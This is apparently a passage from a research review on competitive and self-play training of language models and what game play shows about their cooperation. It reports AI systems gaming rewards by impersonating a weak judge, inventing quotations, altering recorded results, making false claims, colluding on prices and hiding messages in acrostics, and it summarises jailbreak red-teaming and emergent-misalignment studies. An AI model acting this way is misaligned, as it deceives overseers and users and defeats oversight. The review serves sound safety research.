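The negotiation game would be a good test for a change in goals. Negotiation normally has mixed motives, but under a zero-sum score, a deal can't earn both sides a reward. This scoring is close to rewarding the lead over one rival (w = −1). Researchers could tell the trained model that only its own points now count, then offer it the earlier choice between 3 points for each side and 2 for itself with none for the other. If it chose the 2 points more often than the original model did, the competitive goal would have persisted outside the contest.

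### Games that reward lying

Unlike poker, where players bluff with their bets, hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Among Us reward deception in ordinary conversation. A few players secretly work against the rest and try to avoid suspicion, while the majority tries to identify them through discussion and vote them out.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a simplified Among Us. Crewmates move between rooms to complete tasks, while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes. As in Capture the Flag, the final result gave the agents little guidance, so the researchers trained listening and speaking separately. The model learned to listen by predicting the imposter's identity after each message, and it learned to speak by being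 rewarded for messages that made other crewmates more confident about who the real imposter was.

Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as crewmates trained with standard reinforcement learning. They learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, as human players do. The speaking reward encourages a crewmate to lead listeners to the correct answer, whether or not its statements are true. A crewmate that rightly suspected the green player could earn the reward by falsely claiming to have seen green kill someone.

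Sarkar and colleagues study the game from the crewmates' side, but an imposter has more reason to deceive. A useful experiment would be to train one copy of a model only as a crewmate and another only as an imposter, and then ask both to write El and Zou's sales pitches. Both copies would have had the same amount of competition and conversation, so any difference in honesty would more likely come from what their roles rewarded.

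In some Werewolf agents, competitive training can't change how the language model behaves outside the game, because it doesn't alter the model itself. In a system that Zelai Xu and colleagues published in 2024, a language model suggests several statements or actions, and a separate policy trained in a population chooses one. Only the policy learns from the contest. Liu and colleagues describe this system and similar ones for Werewolf and Avalon as designed to win within the rules of their games. A high win rate in such a game is evidence of skill at persuasion or detection, but it is little evidence of how the model would speak to someone outside the game.

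### How a narrow lesson can spread

Competitive training would matter much more if it also changed how a model behaves outside the contest. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour generally, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

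One explanation is that "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that wants to harm the user" fit the training examples equally well. If the network already represents malicious characters from human writing, strengthening that representation may be an easy way to make insecure code more likely. Nothing in the examples limits the malice to programming. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation in 2025. They identified an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in models trained on insecure code, and suppressing it reduced the harmful answers.

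As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the users' requests to say that they wanted it for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what writing the code implied about the assistant.

Some contests are therefore more worrying than others. Poker players expect each other to bluff, so a bluff resembles the insecure code written for a class. An invented claim in a sales pitch breaks an explicit instruction and misleads someone who hasn't agreed to a game of deception. El and Zou's models therefore seem more likely than Liu and colleagues' to become dishonest in other settings. El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment", but they apply it to harm within the tasks they trained on. Any wider effect might also be much weaker than in the insecure-code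 training, where every reply contained a flaw, because most of El and Zou's training messages were probably harmless.

Research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its reward is calculated, also suggests that framing matters. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When they told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Telling a model that it is playing a game with its own rules might offer similar protection in competitive self-play, although nobody seems to have tried it.

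No published experiment appears to use a competitive game as the narrow task and then test the model on broad questions like Betley's. The questions would have to avoid mentioning a contest, because the mention alone can provoke misconduct. In *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models altered the recorded results when told that only the most accurate of three would be developed further.

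Developers could try to stop narrow training from changing a model's behaviour elsewhere by penalising departures from the original model, as human-regularised self-play does with departures from human play. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced emergent misalignment but also worsened performance. A developer who used competition to make a model more capable would have to give up some of that gain.

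### Attackers and defenders

Contests can also make models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and innocent requests to try to make the defender answer the harmful ones or refuse the innocent ones. A separate model, WildGuard, judges the request and the response, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains from that judgement. The innocent requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

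The method uses the worst-case guarantee of a two-player zero-sum equilibrium. Suppose a harmful response scores below zero, a plain refusal scores zero, and a safe and useful response scores above zero. The defending model can always refuse, so at an equilibrium no prompt can bring its average score below zero. The guarantee suits this problem because people who try to trick a model are its opponents.

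Real training may not reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only what the judge recognises as safe. Liu and colleagues also add other rewards and ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. They compared self-play with training the same defender on a fixed set of attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results included:

| Measure | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
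| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Innocent requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, so the defender faced a wider range of tactics. A wrestler or a Go program benefits from a changing opponent in the same way, but here the skill is resisting manipulation.

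The paper's headline improvement of up to 95% matches a single test, in which Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Llama also became somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 66% of cases, down from 76%. The gains also appeared in tests that used other judges or fixed labels, so they don't seem to come only from learning WildGuard's quirks.

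About half the training rewarded the model for producing attacks, yet it became safer as a defender, which counts against the idea that rewarding any harmful behaviour makes a model harmful in general. The model may have learned to keep the two roles separate, like the hide-and-seek network that treated the same agent differently depending on its team. But the other half of the training directly taught it to refuse harmful requests, which could have hidden any damage from playing the attacker. A better test would be to train a copy only as an attacker and then check how it behaves as an ordinary assistant.

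### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate training also uses an opponent to expose mistakes, but its judge is easier to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not learn during training. They chose this setup to imitate a future in which people or older models have to supervise more capable models.

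In the ordinary version, the model writes a solution and receives the judge's approval as its reward. In the debate version, a copy of the model critiques the solution before the judge votes. If a fraction r of eight votes favours the solution, the solver receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. Neither reward uses the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. It inserted text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it:

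| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

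The critic could also win by misleading the judge. In early trials it wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A word limit restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought the final accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

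Instructions made little difference to what the players learned when the contest rewarded something else. Kenton and colleagues told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacking was the only way to earn reward. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. El and Zou's models also produced more false claims despite instructions to stay faithful to the source.

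Debate can have mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Neither a stable judge nor a correct answer to a maths problem shows that a model has become generally honest. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on deception and scheming to future work.

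### When deception pays

The differences between these contests largely explain their different results:

| What the model does | Who decides the result | What wins | Does misleading others help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes sales pitches | Simulated customers who see only the pitches | The more appealing pitch | Yes, if the false claim is attractive |
| Plays poker | The rules of the game | The better hand, or a successful bluff | Yes, but the opponent expects it |
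| Defends against attacks | A separate safety model | A safe answer, without needless refusals | No, unless it fools the safety model |
| Solves problems in a debate | A weaker model that also reads a critique | A convincing solution | Less often, because the critic gains by exposing errors |
| Criticises solutions in a debate | The same weaker model | A convincing objection | Yes, if nobody refutes it |

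A simple calculation, not taken from the literature, shows what designers can change. Suppose a false claim raises a message's chance of winning by g if nobody notices it, and lowers that chance by l if somebody does. If the chance of being caught is d, the claim changes the chance of winning by

(1 − d)g − dl

on average, so training favours making it when d is below g/(g + l). El and Zou's customers see only the two pitches and have no product description to check them against, so d is close to zero. A critic in a debate raises d, and so would real customers who could return the product.

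Designers can also reward truthfulness directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations, such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. It measures deception by how far the buyer's beliefs about the house end up from the facts, which catches misleading omissions as well as false statements. Training with a reward aimed at reducing deception cut it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Training a model to persuade someone over several turns therefore need not teach it to deceive them, if the reward accounts for what the listener ends up believing.

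### Selection without training

Competition can also change a population of agents even when none of them learns anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answer hard arithmetic questions. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. Agents that run out of money are replaced by new ones, whose prompts are altered copies of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

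Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carry no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) of output costs 1 unit. Agents in this second market initially used about 309 tokens per answer, and at that rate a typical agent would go bankrupt after five rounds.

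After 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and token use roughly halved. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, accuracy tended to rise, so the drop came from selection, not from the way they rewrote the prompts.

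The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they can't have been scheming to save money. They also never met, so they could not gain by harming one another. The result was a loss of competence, not a new hostile goal. Still, it shows that testing one agent's intentions may miss a problem caused by which agents survive.

Agents that do interact can become deceptive. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a bidding contest by Ying and colleagues in which agents rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. But selection can also favour cooperation. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents decided how much to give one another, and the better-scoring half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on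 GPT-4o, so the underlying model can matter as much as the rules of the contest. All of these changes are in prompts or written strategies, so the same model would behave as before without that text.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little that would show whether these findings apply to the models people use. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that Google DeepMind has trained a capable model by self-play, but they used a private dataset and training algorithm, and they don't report that any released Gemini model had debate training. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a related experiment that trained a model to write solutions a weaker model could check. Neither study describes how a company trained a product.

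Published descriptions of leading models generally mention reinforcement learning without listing every task it involved. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model competed with copies of itself, whether its reward depended on rank, or how much of its training was competitive. They also can't compare a released model with a version trained without competition, which they would need to do to attribute bad behaviour to competition.

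Competitive training can also happen after a developer releases a model. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed them to train the model to sell products and attract likes. A company that trained the model to sell its own products would have no particular reason to tell its customers, and OpenAI's description of the original model would not cover the extra training.

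## What does the play of current language models reveal about their willingness to cooperate?

Outsiders can't see how a developer trained a released model, but they can put the model in a game and record what it does. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. They also found that the same model can look cooperative or selfish depending on its partner, or even on the names of the moves.

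### Twenty-five models compared

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt gives the rules, the number of rounds and both players' moves so far. It labels the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model can't cooperate simply by picking the word "cooperate".

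The models did about equally well at coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
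| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation over four generations, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. But that series mixes model sizes, since Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell sharply, from 50.3% to 6.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini had. The rise in cooperation among Google's models is easier to interpret because it holds within the Flash line.

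The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly smaller ones, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. The choice of opponents can affect how often a model cooperates if it reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The figures for GPT-5 Nano were 2.1% and 1.0%. These two models, the most and least cooperative in the study, would therefore behave almost identically against a permanent defector after the first round. They differ in how they treat a cooperator, by far more than the choice of opponents could explain.

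The newest models compared were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer ones, and cooperation changed so much between earlier versions that these figures are a poor guide to how much the latest models cooperate.

### The last round

In the last round of a repeated game, a partner can no longer return a favour or retaliate, so cooperating makes sense only for a player whose w is above the threshold for a single prisoner's dilemma, which lies between 1/4 and 2/3. The last round is therefore one of the few points in these games that might reveal the agent's goal.

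Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. A competent agent with w near 0 would play like this. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

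Claude Opus 4.6 may also have treated the last round like any other. If it responded at its usual rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds when about three fifths of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. To distinguish habit from concern for the other player, researchers could change the last round so that cooperating lowers the model's score by more than it raises its partner's. A model that gives both scores equal weight would then defect, while a model with a habit of returning cooperation would probably still cooperate.

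### Reasoning models and free-riding

A model that reasons well should more easily work out that it can gain by defecting. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a shared pot that grows and is then split equally. Seven agents played for 15 rounds and received 20 tokens each round. In each round they also chose between two groups, one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

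The game multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven agents are in the same group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 to the agent that gave it and 1.37 in total to the other six. Leaving aside rewards and punishments, an agent gains by contributing only if w is above 0.77/1.37, or about 0.56, even though all seven do better when everyone contributes than when no one does.

The researchers counted an agent as free-riding when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview did this in 69% and 51% of cases. Four models without special training in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never did. They contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 18.3 for people in the experiment that inspired the study.

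It isn't clear that reasoning itself caused the free-riding. All the reasoning models came from one developer. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode in 7% of cases at its low reasoning setting, 0% at medium and 30% at high, so free-riding didn't rise steadily with more reasoning. Affonso made a cleaner comparison by testing two models with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within half a percentage point of each other. The o1 models may have free-ridden because of something else in the training that made them good at reasoning.

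### Cooperation after each stage of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looked at training more directly by comparing different stages of the same models. It tested three versions of each of seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version was trained to predict text, the fine-tuned version was also trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the final version was trained further on preferences or rewards.

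Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. These games tested the models without training them, unlike self-play training. On average across six of the games, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in fine-tuned models and 11 points in final models.

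Liu and colleagues also compared repeated play with single decisions. The table shows how much more the final version cooperated than the fine-tuned one, in percentage points:

| Game | Single decision | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Paying to benefit others | −1.7 | −4.2 |
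| Joining a project that needs enough members | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Investing and returning money | −3.9 | +0.2 |

In the first three games, the final version looked more cooperative in a single decision but less cooperative in repeated play, so testing only single decisions would have misled a developer. The shift was consistent only in the volunteering game, where it appeared in all seven families. In the shared-pot game, the change averaged −9.4 points but varied widely between families, and two of the seven changed in the opposite direction.

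A possible explanation is that one copy defects, the other withdraws in response, and each then sees a growing record of the other's defections. A model that is quick to withdraw and slow to forgive would do worse the more of this record it could see.

The base models' higher cooperation doesn't necessarily show goodwill. In the game of paying to benefit others, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, close to chance, however much the others stood to gain. The later versions cooperated 9% to 16% of the time, but some of that drop may be because they took the payoffs into account.

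The most useful result for the question of self-play is that cooperation fell even though Liu and colleagues describe no competitive training. Most of the increase in the models' sensitivity to the history of play had already appeared after they learned from demonstrations. A drop in cooperation from one version of a commercial model to the next is therefore poor evidence that its developer used competitive training. Later training can also raise cooperation. In one model family, reinforcement learning on following instructions increased it in both single decisions and repeated play.

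### The names of the moves

Some models' cooperation depends on wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four older open models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, answering each time with only the name of a move. They then changed how the prompt presented the game:

| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
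|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed game, "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models always cooperated when the moves had their usual names. When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", they cooperated about half the time or less, although the incentives were the same. On six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%.

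This resembles the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. In discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, "choose the move called Cooperate" and "choose the move that makes both players better off" pick out the same action. Changing the labels separated these two rules and showed that the larger models' cooperation depended on the word. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that the later layers of Llama-3-8B pushed strongly towards cooperation when the prompt used the usual labels but not when it used neutral ones.

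The larger models' cooperation depended on what their partner did. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which almost always defected in the named game, they soon defected too. They also mostly defected when the researchers asked them to reason step by step before choosing, even with the usual labels. So the word seems to have triggered a quick cooperative answer that reasoning could override.

Some cooperation by language models doesn't depend on the word, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most rounds of Affonso's games when the only labels were letters. But a model may recognise a famous game from its payoffs alone and do what its training text or its developer taught it to do there. Its choices would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in a situation that nobody has described to it as a dilemma.

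### Misconduct among rivals

A simulated business is less recognisable, and it gives agents more ways to misbehave. El and Zou's models made more false claims after being trained to win over an audience, but competition might bring out misconduct even without such training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They used Vending-Bench Arena, where agents, usually four, run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Each agent tries to maximise its own profit and can email the others. The instructions neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty or price-fixing.

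Across 20 runs with 13 models, Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Every run included at least one such email. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a plan to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, and many may have been mistakes. The researchers examined the agents' summarised reasoning for 131 of these emails and found no confirmed intent to deceive, although such summaries can leave things out. Of the false claims, 137 were about payments, which the agents could have checked in their bank records. Without the false-claim emails, the overall rate falls to 4.4%, but misconduct still appears in 17 of the 20 runs.

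The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same rival. This looks like the reciprocity in the repeated games, applied to misconduct.

Cooperation between sellers comes at their customers' expense, as in the pricing test with GPT-4o. An agent that scores high on cooperation in a two-player game could also be likely to join a cartel.

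Li and colleagues also compared how 12 of the models performed when running a vending business alone and among rivals. The models made an average profit of $3,076 alone and $1,447 among rivals. The comparison covered profit and other business results but not honesty, so it doesn't show that competition caused the misconduct. An agent without rivals has nobody to fix prices with, but it still writes to suppliers, so researchers could check whether the same model lies to suppliers more when it has competitors.

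In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made harmful choices with and without rivals. Ten models played investors who chose internet memes to post and earned points when a simulated audience liked the memes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or advocated violence. When an agent played alone but had to meet a financial target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. The researchers traced most of this increase to the threat of elimination.

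In a tournament where all ten models competed and could see one another's karma, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most finished last. Sakib and colleagues had set the payoffs so that harmful memes earned less on average, once the risk of removal was included, so the result doesn't show that markets reward good behaviour in general. With different payoffs, the same models might have finished in the opposite order.

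Rivals alone had a less consistent effect than the threat of elimination. Compared with playing alone without pressure, six models chose harmful memes more often in the tournament and four chose them less often. The average rose only from about 43% to 46%. The tournament also penalised agents for posting to the same community at the same time, so the presence of rivals wasn't its only difference from solo play. These results suggest that what an agent stands to lose may matter more than whether it has competitors, but a single tournament isn't enough to establish this.

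### Unfamiliar partners

An agent can also want to cooperate but lack the skill. A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 tested how well agents found opportunities for mutual gain with partners they had never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Entrants wrote code to guide a language model through social situations such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends or organising a strike. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged their agents on new ones.

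Each agent played in two kinds of group. In the first, most players were copies of the agent, and a few others followed a different strategy, such as stubbornness or unconditional kindness. In the second, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with other players' habits. The second kind is more like the situation of an agent that has trained with copies of itself and then meets people. The agents were moderately successful at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

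Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goal only by finding mutual gains. The contest is therefore a good test of cooperative skill, but not of whether an agent would help a partner at its own expense. The models are now old, so newer ones may be more skilled.

### Why these results don't isolate self-play

Commercial models can differ in training text, size, demonstrations, reinforcement learning tasks and safety training all at once, and any of these differences could change how often a model cooperates. Developers rarely disclose these details, so we can't count GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% as evidence about self-play.

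Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's use of written principles in training may explain why its models behave so consistently, but says the data can't establish the cause. But Li and colleagues found that average misconduct rates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about 4 percentage points of one another, while models from the same developer often differed by much more.

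Liu and colleagues removed some of these differences by comparing stages of one model. But each stage changes several things, and the stages they compared don't isolate the effect of training against copies. Piche and colleagues came closer by comparing the same models before and after self-play, but only in the games used for training.

In all these studies, the models played with other language models or simple programs. The human figures come from earlier experiments in which people played with people. A model might treat a person better than it treats another program, because its developer trained it to help users, or worse, if its cooperation depends on a partner that responds to every defection.

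## Can goals learned among artificial agents be made to extend to humans?

An agent that has learned to cooperate with other programs may not cooperate with people. Designers might prevent this by putting human commands into the training world, no longer rewarding agents for harming one another, or making a human's goal the agent's own task. Researchers have tried some of these methods in small games, but the ones aimed most directly at competitive training are still only proposals.

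### Orders that go against the agents' motives

*Multi-agent safety* describes the danger that agents will come to want resources for their own sake, and proposes a remedy. Ngo would add instructions from humans, or from simulated humans, to the training world, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If foragers have learned to gather food, an order to gather food teaches them nothing about obedience, because greedy and obedient agents would both follow it. An order to throw food away distinguishes the two, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

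The orders needn't resemble anything people want done. Ngo even sees a benefit in orders people would hate to see carried out in the real world, since an agent can't learn to follow those by learning our usual preferences. He also wants the orders to come very clearly from humans. He thinks evolution failed to make people care directly about passing on their genes because that idea was too abstract to become a human motivation, and a plain order might avoid this problem.

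In the discussion under the post, Hubinger objected that Ngo's argument about the chief executive also applies to this remedy. Agents that already want to survive and gather resources might learn that obeying humans helps them do both, without coming to value obedience for itself. Hubinger (2020) repeats the concern in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Ngo agreed that the concern remained, but replied that the timing is very different. Training an agent to be a chief executive might begin 99% of the way through its training, while training on instructions could begin at 20%, when its motives have had less time to become fixed. Instructions can also be chosen to push against those motives, which is much harder to do with a chief executive's work.

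The reply seems stronger if the reward for obedience exists only in the training signal. An agent that wants food doesn't get more by throwing it away, so it would obey as a means to that goal only if it understood that it was in training and wanted to protect the goal. An agent a fifth of the way through training may not be capable of this reasoning. But if disobedient agents die or go hungry inside the simulation, even a simple agent can learn to obey out of self-interest. Another reader pointed out that such an agent would have no reason to obey once it left the simulation and no longer faced the threat.

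The same reader noticed that agents that obey a voice from the sky are easy to exploit. One of them could climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others would then learn to distrust any order that wasn't worded exactly like the real ones, and might later ignore a person who phrased a request differently.

### Obedience between agents

It is hard for humans to supply as many commands as training needs, so Ngo later suggested that agents could learn obedience from one another. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands and feedback, not the instructions. The planner's task changes partway through, so the worker has to keep listening. Each worker trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

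Ngo hopes the worker will end up with no goal except doing what the planner wants. Resources are useful for most tasks, so training must include cases where gathering them is worse than following orders. It could also help if the worker sees less of the world than the planner, because it will then rarely gain by disobeying a command. Letting agents easily write down what they know for others to read could help too, because it gives them more reason to listen to each other than to work everything out alone.

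Ngo worries that the worker will learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not humans. He would include some training with people, but he expects it to be too expensive to make up more than a small part of the total. A reader also objected that nothing makes the planner and worker use English, and that even sensible English sentences could carry a secret message in the first letters of their words. The worker could then perfectly obey commands in a code that no person knows, much as the Hanabi agents gave hints private meanings.

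Researchers could test for both problems by replacing the planner with a person. If the worker tries to help but misunderstands the person, the pair has failed to coordinate. If it understands the person but follows a planner whose orders conflict with the person's, its obedience doesn't extend to humans in the way designers need.

Ngo reports no experiments for either of his proposals. Both appear in his series *Shaping safer goals*, where he calls all the techniques speculative brainstorming and says he isn't confident in any of them.

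### Starting with competition and moving away from it

The series also includes a plan to use competition only at the start of training. Ngo ranks four kinds of training from safest to most dangerous: answering questions, limited tasks such as single games, general tasks in a large simulation, and competition among many agents. He expects the safest kinds to be the hardest routes to general intelligence, but suspects most of the difficulty lies in getting started. Developers could therefore begin with competition and move the agent to a safer kind of training each time it became competent enough.

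Ngo draws an analogy with Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two, learned language through taps on her hand and went on to write 12 books. He suggests that she could learn from so little information because evolution had already prepared her brain. An agent prepared by competition might likewise learn from simpler tasks that an agent without that preparation could not learn from.

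The plan works only if the agent keeps its abilities and loses its competitive motives. Ngo's own argument about the chief executive gives a reason to doubt that it will lose those motives, although the plan's later stages would be much longer than a brief fine-tuning. If training has low path dependence, early motives won't persist just because they came first, but the agent's abilities might not persist either. Hundreds of millions of games helped the hide-and-seek agents only a little on new tasks.

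Ngo suggests that, before each move to a safer stage, researchers remove the part of the network that pursues goals. This requires a part that they can find and cut out without ruining the rest, and he lists whether such a part exists as a research question.

As Ngo noted at the time, developers of language models work in the opposite order and leave reinforcement learning until last. The success of those models weakens the case for his plan, because developers didn't need to start with a dangerous competitive stage.

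### Scoring agents without rewarding harm

If competition remains part of training, designers can still change how they score it. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, which removes the most direct of their four routes to spite. The difference is clearest with two agents. Suppose each can either gather 3 points or smash the other's basket, which earns nothing and costs the other agent 4 points:

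| | Other gathers | Other smashes |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Smashes | 0, −1 | −4, −4 |

If training reinforces each agent for its own points, gathering is 3 points better whatever the other does, so both learn to gather and end up with 3. If training instead reinforces each agent for its lead over the other, smashing is 1 point better whatever the other does, because it turns a tie into a lead of 1 or a deficit of 1 into a tie. Both then learn to smash and end up with −4.

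Under relative scoring, an agent gains by harming a single rival whenever the rival loses more points than the agent does. Under absolute scoring, it never gains from an attack that lowers its own score. The incentive to harm a rival shrinks with more players. If there are two rivals and the agent's score is its lead over their average, smashing one basket lowers that average by only 2 points, less than the 3 the agent gives up.

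Designers who still want a ranking can remove the reward for harming opponents. Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple way to do this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Tournament organisers divide the entrants into two groups, and each entrant plays only members of the other group but is ranked only within its own. An entrant can then no longer improve its rank by hurting an opponent. However, each entrant meets about half as many opponents, so the scores are less reliable. Entrants may also become spiteful again if outsiders combine the two rankings and give prestige to the overall winner.

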